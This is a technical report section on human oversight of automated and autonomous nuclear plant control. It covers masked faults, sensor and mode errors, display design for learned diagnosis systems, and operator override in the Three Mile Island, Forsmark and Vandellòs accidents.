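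The network's own score for a diagnosis does not solve this problem. Many networks divide 100% among the accident types they were trained on, so one of those types can receive a high score even when the real accident is something else. Designers can treat a score of 90% as a probability only if they have shown that diagnoses with that score are right about 90% of the time. Even then, that holds only for accidents like the ones they tested.

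For planning, there may be no single correct answer to count. One of Seoung and Lee's cooldown agents would appear perfectly reliable if judged only on staying within the cooling limit, but it failed because it cooled the plant much too slowly. A useful statement of reliability would have to name the accident, the goal and the limits. For example, it might say that in 200 simulated tube ruptures the system never exceeded the cooling limit and always reached shutdown cooling within a stated time. By the earlier calculation, that record would still allow a failure rate of up to 1.5%, and only for tube ruptures that resemble the simulated ones.

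## Hidden plant faults, mode errors and added tasks

Automation can leave operators misinformed even when it works as designed. The autopilot of the Boeing 747 described earlier hid a failing engine by compensating for it, an effect known as masking. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, so that operators do not see the trend.

### How a controller hides a leak

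Suppose a tank supplies 6 kg of water per second to the plant. A controller keeps the tank's level constant by adjusting a make-up valve, which can deliver up to 10 kg/s. The tank then starts to leak, and the leak grows by 0.5 kg/s every minute. After t minutes, the make-up flow needed to hold the level is

M(t) = 6 + 0.5t

This reaches 10 kg/s after 8 minutes, when the valve is fully open. After that, the tank loses water at an increasing rate, and by minute t it has lost 15 × (t − 8)² kg. If the valve had stayed at 6 kg/s throughout, the tank would have lost 15t² kg.

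| Minutes | Leak (kg/s) | Make-up with the controller (kg/s) | Water lost with the controller (kg) | Water lost with the valve fixed (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 240 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 960 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 60 | 1,500 |
| 12 | 6 | 10 | 240 | 2,160 |

Suppose a low-level alarm sounds once the tank has lost 240 kg. If the valve stays in a fixed position, the alarm sounds after 4 minutes, and an operator who then opens the valve fully can still add water 2 kg/s faster than the tank loses it. If the controller is running, the alarm sounds after 12 minutes, when the valve is already fully open and the tank is still losing 2 kg/s. The controller kept the tank full for 8 minutes, but this only helps if someone uses the time to look for the leak.

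The best early signal was the difference between make-up flow and outflow, which equals the leak rate as long as the level is steady. An alarm set to a difference of 1 kg/s would have sounded after two minutes, six minutes before the level began to fall. Make-up flow alone is a weaker signal because it also rises when the plant draws more water.

A crew can similarly compare the water pumped into the primary circuit with the water let out. This check is less reliable during a cooldown, because coolant shrinks as it cools and the circuit needs extra water even without a leak. A learned controller could make a fault harder to detect by spreading the compensation over several valves, so that none moved far.

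### Whether the plant or the automation has failed

When the level finally falls, the operator still has to find out why. The cause may be in the tank, the valve, the sensor or the controller.

| Fault | Displayed level | Measured flows | Controller's command | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing leak | Steady, then falls | Make-up above outflow | Open the valve | Isolate the leak or find more water |
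| Level sensor drifting low | Steady, then may fall | Make-up above outflow | Open the valve | Reduce make-up |
| Make-up valve jammed partly shut | Falls | Make-up below outflow | Open the valve | Use another supply |
| Faulty controller | Falls | Make-up below outflow | Close the valve | Control the valve by hand |

A leak and a drifting level sensor can produce the same readings but need opposite responses. As the sensor drifts low, the controller adds water to bring the reading back to normal, so the real level rises. An operator who assumed a leak and added more water could overfill the tank. A second level sensor or water collecting in a drain would help the operator tell the two faults apart.

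The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in December 2025 but based on a 2010 draft, reviews research on this problem. In an experiment by Reising and Sanderson, 44 college students ran a simulated pasteurization plant and had to diagnose failures of the process or its sensors. They used one of two displays, with either a full or a reduced set of sensors. In three of the four combinations, fewer than half their diagnoses were correct. They did best with a graphical display and the full set of sensors, and worst with the same display and the reduced set.

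With fewer sensors, the computer calculated some of the displayed values from others. In the leaking tank, for example, a computer could estimate make-up flow by adding the outflow to the rate of change in stored water. After four minutes the level was steady, so the computer would display 6 kg/s when the real flow was 8 kg/s. The display would not show the 2 kg/s difference between make-up flow and outflow that could reveal the leak.

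Trained crews have trouble with false readings too. The Halden Reactor Project gave two crews accident scenarios, such as a steam generator tube rupture, with missing or incorrect readings. The crews noticed the problem in most scenarios, but missed it when they were concentrating on the details of a procedure or on another part of the accident.

When the crews noticed a bad reading, it was usually because someone had pointed it out to the whole crew as suspicious. They then checked it against other readings, or did something that should have changed it, such as opening a valve. Bad readings still caused confusion and delay, and sometimes led a crew to the wrong procedure. Two crews are too few to show how often this would happen.

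### When the automation uses the same bad reading

In June 2006, St. Lucie Unit 2 in Florida exceeded its licensed power because of a software error. According to the NRC study, the software calculated a feedwater flow slightly below the real one and used it to calculate the reactor's power. The control room display therefore showed less power than the reactor was producing, and an operator raised the power past the limit. An automatic controller using the same figure would also have raised it past the limit.

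When a controller and the operators' display share sensors, a sensor fault affects both. The controller calculates its commands from the false readings, and the commands look reasonable to operators who check them against the same readings. For example, if a tank's only level sensor drifts low, the controller overfills the tank while the display shows a normal level.

Designers can program a computer to compare duplicate sensors and look for impossible values or sudden jumps. These checks can catch a sensor that disagrees with another, but they may miss an error in a later calculation, such as the one at St. Lucie. A crew can also test a doubtful reading by operating a valve, as the Halden crews did. An autonomous system could run such a test only if its designers had provided for it.

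A computer failure can also leave old readings on the screen. The NRC study quotes an account of a chemical plant whose control computer became so overloaded during a disturbance that it stopped updating the displays. While they waited for a response, the operators kept moving valves until some were fully open or closed. This made the disturbance worse, and the unit eventually went into an emergency shutdown.

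The study also analyzes 22 ways the controller of a main feedwater valve could fail while a plant ran at full power. Five would end automatic control. The control room would have some indication of each, but no alarm would draw attention to it, so the operators might be slow to take over. The other 17 would leave automatic control working, and eight of those would give no indication at all. Such a hidden failure might do no harm until something else failed.

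One of the 22 failures would affect only the display, which would show a falsely low steam generator level. The controller does not use the displayed signal and would keep working correctly. An operator might respond to the display by adding too much feedwater and cause a reactor trip, though the NRC considers this unlikely because other displays would show the true level. Disagreement between separate signals can therefore reveal a fault, but the crew still has to work out which signal is right. The analysis covered one design and did not test any operators.

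### Mode errors and automation surprises

A mode is a setting that determines what a system controls or how it responds to a command. For example, *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems* (Andersson, 2010) examines Swedish nuclear plants' turbine automation, which can start a turbine in manual, step or automatic mode. An operator makes a mode error by doing something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another.

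The NRC's *Soft Controls* (2000) describes a mode error that disabled the main alarm panel at a US nuclear plant. An operator was using a workstation outside the control room to retrieve old alarm data. A switch in the wrong position on another panel had put the alarm recorder into data-transfer mode.

The usual command for printing alarms was Alt-L, but the computer received Ctrl-L. In data-transfer mode, Ctrl-L was a valid command that required more input. The recorder stopped communicating with the alarm panel while it waited for that input, and the workstation gave little or no sign of this. The crew did not notice for more than an hour, until an operator saw, on a backup printer, an alarm that had not appeared on the panel.

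Modes can also change without an operator's command. At another US plant, a brief loss of power to the control logic switched the feedwater pumps from automatic to manual control. The water level in the reactor rose until an alarm sounded. Researchers call it an "automation surprise" when automation does something its operators did not expect.

Automation surprises contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco on July 6, 2013, which killed three passengers. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the Boeing 777 was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed" to descend faster. The aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so it began to climb instead.

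The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the automatic throttle to "hold", a mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. At 500 feet the speed was correct but falling. The engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700. The crew noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late.

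The NTSB listed the unintended switching-off of automatic speed control among the probable causes, along with the crew's poor management of the descent, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and late decision to abandon the landing. It also found that complex automation, poorly explained in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, had made a mode error more likely, and that the crew's nonstandard communication had contributed. According to the NTSB's slides *Operational Factors*, the pilot did not announce the selection of the descent mode, and an announcement might have given the others a chance to question it.

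Asiana acknowledged that the crew failed to monitor airspeed. But the airline argued that the throttle should have been designed to maintain speed even in hold mode, according to GBH's news report *NTSB* (2014). In ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco*, the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that pilots should watch for surprises from the automation and that designers should minimize them. The accident supports both points. The crew had clear signs that the approach was going wrong, and the automation made it easy to lose speed control unintentionally.

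In a nuclear plant, an operator who corrected one action of an autonomous system could similarly turn off another function without realizing it. Showing the current mode on a screen would help, but the indication can be wrong. In one of the feedwater failures that the NRC study analyzed, a faulty signal indicates to the main computer that the valve controller is in manual when it is in automatic. The computer then stops controlling the valve and follows the controller's output, so automatic control is lost although nobody has turned it off.

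### The work of running the interface

Operators of automation have to configure it, monitor it and find the right displays while also looking after the plant. Human factors researchers call interface management a secondary task because it does not control the plant directly, but it takes time and attention away from the tasks that do.

A digital control room made it easier to collect and combine information but added the work of managing the interface, according to a study cited in *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2023). Mistaken mouse clicks and data-entry errors seemed to become more likely, and operators knew less about what their colleagues were doing. In another study, touchscreens lowered overall workload, but operators made more navigation errors and missed more events.

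Lin and colleagues also compared students using automated procedures with an earlier group that used paper procedures on a similar touchscreen interface. The automated group reported less workload overall but rated the demand of judging the timing of events by sight at 66 out of 100, compared with 43 for the paper group. Automation may have added this demand, but the automated group also worked alone rather than in crews of three, so the effect of automation cannot be separated from that of crew size.

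### Slips with on-screen controls

A soft control, such as an on-screen button or slider, works through software rather than a fixed physical connection. To change a pump's flow, an operator may have to find the right display, select the pump, open an input window and type a value. A physical knob is always in the same place and usually does one thing.

Stubler and O'Hara's *When Soft Controls Get Slippery* (1998) reported on visits to control rooms at five nuclear plants, three fossil-fuel plants and five chemical plants. They interviewed staff, had them walk through tasks, and reviewed incidents in several industries. They found that soft controls were especially prone to five kinds of slips, which are errors where someone intends the right action but does another or forgets to act.

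| Slip | What the operator does | How soft controls contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Description error | Selects the wrong component | Many components have the same icon |
| Mode error | Gives a command meant for another mode | One device has several functions |
| Misordered sequence | Skips, repeats or reverses steps | Earlier steps may be on other displays |
| Capture error | Performs a more familiar task instead | Different tasks begin with the same steps |
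| Loss of activation | Forgets an action or why it was needed | Opening a new display removes a reminder |

Skilled operators still make slips because they perform familiar actions with little conscious attention. The NRC report on soft controls cites a word-processing experiment in which experts made mode errors more often than beginners.

Typing a number is particularly risky because one extra keystroke can turn a flow of 57 gallons per minute into 577, whereas a knob usually has to be turned further to make a bigger change. Stubler and O'Hara suggest arrow buttons that change the value in steps, or a bar that shows how large the value is before the operator confirms it. If an operator typed the wrong target into an autonomous system, the error could be harder to spot because the system might control the plant well, but toward the wrong target.

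Stubler and O'Hara found that many plants had expensive safety systems to limit the consequences of errors but lacked cheaper features to prevent the errors. Their findings come from 1990s control rooms and do not measure how often each slip occurs. They also found little evidence on which preventive features work best or how well they work together, so they advised designers to test complete interfaces with users.

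## What the display must show about the plant and the automation

The display for an autonomous emergency system has to show both the state of the plant and what the automation is doing, in a form that a crew can read during an accident. Operators who see only plant readings have to guess what the automation is doing, while those who see only the automation's status can miss a fault that it is compensating for.

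The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, which the agency's staff use to review control rooms, give detailed advice on what displays should show. The third revision, from 2020, has a section on automation that draws on O'Hara and Higgins's review of the research. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) produced a fourth revision but do not list automation among the updated sections. The guidelines are not requirements, so a design that departs from one can still pass review. Some apply specifically to operation by consent or by exception, but only the general ones apply to fully autonomous operation.

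The research behind this advice is limited. O'Hara and colleagues noted in 2010 that many of the studies they reviewed had students do fairly simple tasks on desktop computers. Researchers had also studied display design for automation much less than trust or levels of automation, and mostly looked at very general features of displays.

### What operators need to know about the automation

According to O'Hara and colleagues, operators should understand the automation's abilities, limits and goals well enough to predict what it will do. The table applies their principles to an automatic cooldown.

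| What the display shows | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cool to 170 °C at no more than 55 °C per hour | Operators don't notice a wrong target or mode |
| Present action | Opening steam dump valve A from 30% to 40% | Operators lose track of a process they no longer control |
| Progress | 215 °C now, on a trend line toward 170 °C | Slow deviations go unnoticed |
| Reasons | Cooling has fallen behind the planned rate | Operators can't judge whether to rely on a decision |
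| Next action | Stop a reactor coolant pump in about 4 minutes | The automation surprises the crew |
| Limits | Valve A can open another 60% | Compensation hides a fault until the automation can do no more |
| Difficulties | Valve B is not responding | Operators take over late and without a diagnosis |
| Responsibilities | Automation controls temperature; crew isolates the leak | Each side leaves a task to the other |

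Displaying the goal is especially useful with a learned controller, because operators can compare the plant's state with the goal even if they can't explain the valve positions. The NRC gives the example of a controller that keeps a steam generator's water level within a band. If the display shows the band, an operator can see at once that a level outside it is a problem.

The NRC recommends letting operators ask for the reasons behind an automated action. The answer should explain at least what a condition means, what event led to it and what its consequences are. It should be brief at first, with more detail on request. The display should also show which readings the automation is using and how good they are, so that operators can recognize a decision based on a faulty sensor.

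The automation's limits include the situations it can handle as well as the range of its valves. The NRC suggests a color code that is green when conditions match those the automation was designed for, yellow when they deviate, and red when operators can no longer rely on it. Designers have to define those conditions before they can set the colors. Hyun-Chul Lee (2026), in *Human System Interface Design Considerations for Adding an Operator Support System*, argues that designers should use plant conditions to specify the range of events a system can diagnose. For example, a system for diagnosing emergencies typically produces results only after the reactor trips, so until then its display should show that no diagnosis is available.

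When a system that operates by exception runs into difficulty, the NRC recommends identifying the exception, giving operators the information they need to evaluate it, and listing the valid options with the implications of each. If a steam dump valve sticks, for instance, the options might be to cool more slowly with the other valves or to release steam to the open air. The operator could then choose without first working out what the controller had been trying to do.

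### Working out the requirements for one function

A general list doesn't determine what the screen should show for a particular function. *A direct methodology to establish design requirements for human-system interface* (Anuar and Kim, 2014) addresses this problem for automatic systems in nuclear plants. Hyun-Chul Lee recommends drawing sequence diagrams, which show the order of the signals that pass between the operator, the display and the system behind it. A designer can then ask at each step what the operator has to know or decide.

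After a pipe break, the injection pumps must start drawing water from the containment sump once they have nearly emptied their storage tank. Suppose an autonomous system makes this switch and operates by exception, meaning it acts on its own except when a critical decision needs approval, and it treats the switch as a critical decision.

| Step | What happens | What the display must show |
|---|---|---|
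| 1 | The tank level falls | Time until the tank is empty at the present flow |
| 2 | The system checks the sump | Sump level and the sensors that measure it |
| 3 | The system requests approval | Planned valve movements, the deadline, and what happens if nobody answers |
| 4 | The system opens the sump valves, then closes the tank valves | Commanded and actual position of each valve |
| 5 | The pumps draw from the sump | Injection flow and pressure at the pump inlets |
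| If step 4 fails | A sump valve stays shut | The failed valve, the other ways to supply water, and the time left |

The first step requires a time because the tank's water level alone doesn't show how urgent the change is. If the tank holds 300,000 kg of usable water and the pumps draw 150 kg/s, the crew has about 33 minutes. If half the pumps stop, the same level lasts about 67 minutes.

The fourth step calls for both the commanded and the actual position of each valve because a valve may not obey a command. In the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open, but a panel light showed that it had received the signal to close, and operators took this to mean that it was closed. The last row comes from asking how the sequence could fail, so designers who analyzed only the successful sequence would leave it out.

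### Why the plant and the automation belong on one display

O'Hara and colleagues recommend showing the automation together with the equipment it controls, so that operators can quickly tell which has failed. In *Designing Effective Human-Automation-Plant Interfaces*, Jamieson and Vicente (2005) used control theory to set out distinctions that designers of such interfaces should respect, and found that some existing nuclear plant interfaces did not respect them.

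Showing both still won't reveal a compensated fault if every item looks normal by itself. Suppose a steam generator sends out 20 kg/s of steam, and a controller adjusts the feedwater to keep the water level steady. A tube ruptures, and 8 kg/s of water enters from the primary circuit. The controller cuts the feedwater to 12 kg/s, so the level stays normal and the controller appears to be working well. The fault shows up only in the water balance:

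u = dM/dt − (F − S)

Here M is the mass of water in the steam generator, F is the feedwater flow, S is the steam flow, and u is the unexplained flow. With a steady level, u = 0 − (12 − 20) = 8 kg/s. A positive u means water is entering by an unmeasured route, and a negative u means it is escaping.

A display can show this so the operator doesn't have to calculate it. It could draw the flows in and out as two bars and connect their tops with a line. The line is horizontal when the amount of water should be constant and slopes when it should be changing. After the rupture, the line slopes but the water level does not change, so the operator can see the contradiction.

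The balance depends on accurate measurements. If each flow meter can be wrong by 1 kg/s, u can be wrong by 2 kg/s, which is small enough to detect a leak of 8 kg/s but not one of 1 kg/s. The water level also shifts as bubbles in the boiling water grow or shrink, which can briefly distort the balance. The flows have to come from sensors, because a calculated flow can hide the leak.

In ecological interface design, designers start from the plant's purposes, physical laws and equipment instead of a list of expected faults, and choose graphics that let operators see the relationships among them directly. A fault that nobody predicted still obeys the conservation of mass and energy, so it may show up on the display as an imbalance.

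### What simulator tests have found

*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested ecological displays on the Halden project's full-scope simulator of a boiling water reactor. Six crews from the plant that the simulator reproduces took part, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the six turbine operators. These operators also used two kinds of conventional display: a computerized version of the plant's old panels, and an improved version with some added graphics and small trend graphs.

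Procedures covered the faults in three of the six scenarios. A specialist scored the operators' actions against experts' prepared solutions, first for the five to ten minutes before any alarm and then for the 30 to 40 minutes that followed.

The ecological displays had a clear advantage before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered. Elsewhere the differences were negligible. The combined effect of display, scenario type and phase was significant (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores, after adjustment for workload. Lau and colleagues had also expected the ecological displays to help operators deal with unfamiliar faults after the alarm, but found that the displays did not.

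The advantage appeared where operators of an autonomous system would most need it, because a controller that compensates for a fault also delays the alarm. However, each combination of display and scenario type produced only six scores per phase, and the specialist scored the operators live, presumably knowing which display they were using. Small samples are hard to avoid with licensed operators. Anokhin and Ivkin's *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity* reports a four-month trial of an ecological display at the Leningrad plant's simulator, also with six licensed participants.

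These displays were designed to help operators understand the plant, not the automation. In *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, Skjerve, Strand and Saarni (2002) tested two ways of informing operators about the automation. In two experiments on a full-scale simulator, licensed operators dealt with two types of automation malfunction. One interface gave them only implicit information about the automatic system's activity, while the other described it explicitly with graphics and verbal messages.

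The first experiment found no clear effect on the joint performance of operators and automation, but it pointed to specific changes the explicit interface needed. The second found a clear effect, and the researchers then recommended how to design explicit feedback. These experiments are some of the most relevant evidence for an autonomous system because the automation malfunctioned and the participants were licensed operators. They also suggest that adding information about the automation is not enough, because the benefit may depend on details that designers get wrong the first time. Skjerve and Gyrd Skraaning studied how operators and automation work together further in *The quality of human-automation cooperation in human-system interface for nuclear power plants* (2004).

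### What a learned system can show about its conclusions

Some of the NRC's guidelines for decision support come from a 1994 document and suit the technology of that time, when such systems often worked from explicit rules. They recommend that a system be able to list every rule it used, and they give as an example a certainty scale from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). A neural network has no rules to list, so designers have to offer operators something else.

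Two South Korean designs illustrate what the display might show. *Development of Operator Support System for the Abnormal Situations in NPPs* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype called AIDAA, which runs on the Compact Nuclear Simulator. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a diagnosis screen for a commercial plant's control system. Both are meant for disturbances before a reactor trip, when the crew has to pick the right procedure from a large set (about a hundred for the APR1400).

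| What the display can show | What it helps operators judge | Main weakness | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that drove the diagnosis | Whether it rests on relevant and working sensors | Leaves out evidence the network ignored | Both designs |
| Rival diagnoses with confidence levels | What else could be happening | The real accident may not be on the list | Both designs |
| Predicted readings against limits | How much time is left | Depends on the model and on what happens next | AIDAA |
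| Warning of an unfamiliar situation | Whether to use the diagnosis at all | Can give false warnings or miss a new accident | Neither design |

Neither group reports a test with operators, although Cho and Lee plan one. The closest evidence comes from aviation, where pilots in the McGuirl and Sarter experiment described earlier made better use of an aid when they could see its changing confidence level.

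AIDAA calculates how much each reading contributed to a diagnosis with a method called Shapley additive explanations (SHAP). Suppose a network gives a tube rupture a score of 10% on average. In the present accident, the score would be 60% if the network knew only the radiation in the steam line, 20% if it knew only the pressurizer level, and 90% with both. Radiation adds 50 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, for an average of 60. Pressurizer level adds 10 or 30 points, for an average of 20. The score is then

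10 + 60 + 20 = 90

The explanation would still add up if the radiation monitor were broken, so Cho and Lee's screen also shows the results of separate sensor checks and a table of which entry conditions the plant meets for the relevant procedure. The table may be the more useful check on the network, because it compares readings with fixed values that operators already know. It can expose a network error even when the explanation looks convincing, though a faulty sensor could make both the table and the network's output wrong.

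Competing diagnoses are most useful when the display also shows how to tell them apart. If a pipe break has a score of 55% and a tube rupture 40%, an operator needs to know that radiation in the steam line would make the rupture more likely. On Cho and Lee's screen, the leading diagnosis appears in a yellow panel, and operators have to select it to see the alternatives, which a busy crew might never do. The results of the sensor checks appear only when there is a fault, so an empty space could mean either that the sensors are fine or that the check has stopped working.

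AIDAA also predicts the readings that could trip the reactor, two minutes and two hours ahead, and estimates the time until a trip. After a trip, the equivalent estimate would be the time until the plant leaves its pressure-temperature limits or runs out of injection water. The NRC recommends that operators have to request a simulation explicitly and that the display clearly distinguish simulated from real data, since operators could otherwise mistake a predicted temperature for a measured one.

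A prediction can also let operators check whether the plant is responding as expected, as they do when they control it by hand. Suppose a controller starts cooling the plant from 260 °C and the display predicts 235 °C after half an hour. If the reading is 242 °C by then, something is removing less heat than expected, even though the plant is still moving toward its target temperature and no limit is close. The display has to keep the original prediction for this comparison. If it shows only a new forecast every few seconds, each one starts from the current reading and the discrepancy disappears.

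Cho and Lee acknowledge that diagnostic models may behave unpredictably in situations outside their training data, but none of the seven areas of their screen is for a warning about this. Designers could base one on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a set of readings and reconstruct them. It reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The average error over n readings is

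E = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is a reading, scaled so that different units are comparable, and x̂ᵢ is its reconstruction. The display gives a warning when E exceeds a threshold. This can catch an unusual combination of readings even if each one is within its normal range.

The threshold is hard to choose. If 1% of familiar readings exceed it and the system checks once a second, the system produces about 36 false warnings an hour. Designers could require the error to stay above the threshold for 30 seconds, which would remove brief false warnings but delay real ones by half a minute.

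Operators also need to know what to do after such a warning. If no procedure fits, AIDAA lists the plant systems that seem abnormal and suggests actions to restore them. Like symptom-based emergency procedures, these suggestions let the crew act without a complete diagnosis. But they also come from learned models, so a crew facing an unfamiliar accident would still need the critical safety functions as an independent guide.

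### Keeping the display readable in an accident

All this information takes time to read. If an operator needs two seconds for each of the eight items in the first table and checks them once a minute, reading about the automation alone takes 16 seconds of every minute, more than a quarter of the operator's time. The transparent interface described earlier made operators worse at detecting disturbances, which suggests that this demand on their time matters in practice.

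The problem grows when one operator supervises several reactors. At the same rate, four reactors would require 64 seconds of reading per minute. Kim and Kim (2025), in *An Experimental Assessment of Human-System Interface Quality as a Performance Shaping Factor*, studied interface quality in this setting, for highly automated plants whose safety systems use little active equipment. Treating interface quality as a performance shaping factor, a condition that makes human error more or less likely, lets analysts include the display in their risk estimates.

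Designers usually arrange this information in layers. The NRC recommends a top level that shows the automation's status at a glance, with links to more detail. Cho and Lee use three levels: the main results, the variables behind them, and graphs of each variable. All three are on one screen so that operators don't have to switch displays. For automated power changes in a small reactor, Hong and colleagues keep an overview of the procedure, the progress of each step and live readings on a fixed dark display. The window for approving the next step is bright so that it stands out. They do not report testing the design with operators.

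Layered displays can hide information that operators don't know they need, so designers can't choose what goes on the top level only by how often people look at it. The top level should also show evidence that could overturn the automation's conclusion, such as another diagnosis that is almost as likely, an unexplained flow or a warning that the situation is unfamiliar. The NRC also recommends continuously showing the status of the critical safety functions, which matters whether or not the diagnosis is right.

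Some plants always display the most important information in a fixed place. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation added a discussion of such displays to its guide *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025) and expanded the part on automated and autonomous systems. Operators do not have to search for the information, but space is limited, so a fixed place works best for a short list that stays the same from one accident to the next.

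Messages from the automation need grading as well. Hyun-Chul Lee argues that their format should depend on how urgent the information is, how much it matters for safety, and whether operators need facts to compare options. The NRC advises against interrupting operators' work except when a message is important for their awareness or requires them to act. One possible grading for an autonomous emergency system is:

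| Grade | Example | What the display does |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | The system has stopped controlling temperature | Sounds an alarm and shows a message until someone acknowledges it |
| Notify | The mode will change in two minutes | Shows a message in a fixed place without covering other information |
| Record | A valve has moved as planned | Adds an entry to a log |

The grade has to change with the situation. A request to approve the change to the sump can begin as a notification when the tank has 20 minutes of water left, but it should interrupt the crew if nobody has answered by the time five minutes remain. A valve's position may be a routine entry at 40% open and an urgent message at 95%, when the controller has almost no room left to compensate.

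## When operators may stop or override the automation

The crew needs a way to stop the automation when a display shows that it is acting incorrectly, but the same control lets a mistaken crew stop automation that is working correctly. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back a safety system that would have protected the core. At Vandellòs in 1989 and Forsmark in 2006, crews restored functions that automatic systems had lost.

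### Three Mile Island: a crew overrules correct automation

On March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the primary circuit rose, a relief valve on the pressurizer opened, and the reactor tripped. The valve should have closed about 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and coolant escaped. The crew thought it had closed because the panel light described earlier showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

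Two minutes into the accident, low pressure started two high-pressure injection pumps, which together supplied about 1,000 gallons a minute. About two and a half minutes later, operator Edward Frederick shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The water level in the pressurizer was rising, and operators had learned not to let the pressurizer fill completely because pressure then becomes hard to control. They took the high level to mean that the whole circuit had plenty of water. But steam bubbles soon formed in the reactor and pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level kept rising while the circuit lost water.

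The plant lost an average of about 320 gallons of water a minute over the first 100 minutes. Full injection would have supplied about three times that rate, but the reduced flow supplied less than a third of it. If the crew had left the pumps running, the accident would have been minor. The leak continued for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and at one point as much as two-thirds of the core was above the water.

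The crew had other evidence of the leak. A procedure listed a temperature of 200 °F (93 °C) in the valve's drain pipe as a sign that the valve was open, and the pipe reached 285 °F. But the pipe had often run hot because of a small leak, so the crew dismissed the reading.

Derivan defends the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. In 1977 Derivan was the shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant during an event that began almost the same way, with a relief valve that stayed open. If the crew was following its training, telling operators to be more careful would not have solved the problem.

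An automatic system could have failed in the same way. Some plants designed by Westinghouse started injection only when pressure and water level in the pressurizer were both low. If a relief valve had stuck open and the level had been high, injection might not have started. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), issued 17 days after the accident, told these plants to set injection to start on low pressure regardless of the level.

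### Forsmark and Vandellòs: crews replace failed automation

On July 25, 2006, a short circuit outside Forsmark 1, a Swedish boiling water reactor, caused a voltage surge inside the plant. The surge knocked out battery-backed power in two of the four safety trains, which are separate sets of safety equipment. All four emergency diesel generators started, but two could not connect to their trains because the connection depended on the battery-backed power that had failed. The crew also lost some screens and the position indicators for half the control rods.

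According to KSU (2007), the Swedish nuclear industry's training company, the crew followed its emergency procedures and used neutron readings to confirm that the reactor had shut down. After 22 minutes, operators connected the two diesel generators by hand, which also restored the missing displays.

KSU's account supports a more modest view of this intervention than that of Lackman and Söderlund (2013), who call it crucial in *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed*. The other two trains cooled the core throughout, and the water level never fell below 1.9 meters above the core, although the reactor did lose some of its coolant inventory (Duchac and Noël, 2011, *Disturbances in the European Nuclear Power Plant Safety Related Electrical Systems*). The crew restored a safety margin that the plant would have needed if anything else had failed. KSU estimates that with no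 diesel generators and no outside power, the crew would have had 40 to 60 minutes to restore power by hand, and some fuel damage might still have occurred.

Nord Pool (2006), the Nordic power exchange, reported that the Swedish regulator required secure power for the control room displays and a way to control the backup gas turbine from the control room before the plant could restart. Operators need working displays and controls to use their authority to stop or override the automation.

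People had to do more at Vandellòs 1, a gas-cooled reactor in Spain. On October 19, 1989, a turbine failed and started a fire that burned for more than six hours. Operators tripped the reactor by hand, according to the Spanish nuclear regulator's account in *Lecciones aprendidas del Accidente de Vandellós I* (Cid, 2019). Lackman and Söderlund describe the trip as automatic, but a second presentation from the regulator (CSN, 2019) also lists it as manual.

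The flood of alarms then froze the computer that operators used to monitor and control equipment, although a separate computer still displayed about 100 key readings. The valves supplying water to cool the reactor closed when they lost compressed air. Staff went into the reactor building and worked them by hand, which was possible because, according to Lackman and Söderlund, each had a handwheel.

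Cooling was inadequate and intermittent, and the water flow recovered only after about three hours. By then, the gas pressure had come within 0.4 bar of opening the safety valves, which Pérez Sanz (2019), in *30 años del accidente de Vandellós 1*, treats as a sign of how close the plant came to releasing radioactive material. Plant staff told Pérez Sanz that the response was complete chaos, but it prevented fuel damage. However, Cid notes that the fire suppression system did not operate because someone had blocked it from the control room.

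These accidents can't show whether operators make up for failed automation more often than they keep it from working, because Lackman and Söderlund chose two cases in which people had helped. They also point out that incident reports overrepresent human error, since an operator who prevents an incident early usually leaves nothing to report.

### The US rule and what it leaves open

In US guidance, the principle that O'Hara and colleagues call the "locus of authority" is that people should generally be in charge of automation and able to redirect it, stop it and take control if necessary. Automation may still start actions that people cannot perform reliably in the time available, or a critical action that they have failed to take, such as a reactor trip.

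Forsmark and Vandellòs support the general rule, because crews had to act when automation could not. Three Mile Island shows a gap in the rule. The exceptions cover when automation may start an action without people, but not when people may stop it. At Three Mile Island, injection correctly started automatically, and Frederick then used his general authority as an operator to reduce it. He believed this was necessary, so a rule that lets operators intervene "if necessary" would not have stopped him.

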